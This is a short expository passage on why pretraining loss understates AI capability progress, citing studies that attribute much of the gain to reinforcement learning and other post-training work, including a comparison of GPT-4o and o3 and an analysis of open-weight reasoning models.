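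Pretraining loss also does not capture improvements that companies make after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and developers reward the successful ones.

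These later improvements may account for a large part of recent progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's. If it does, a complete record of a company's pretraining would explain only about half of its progress.
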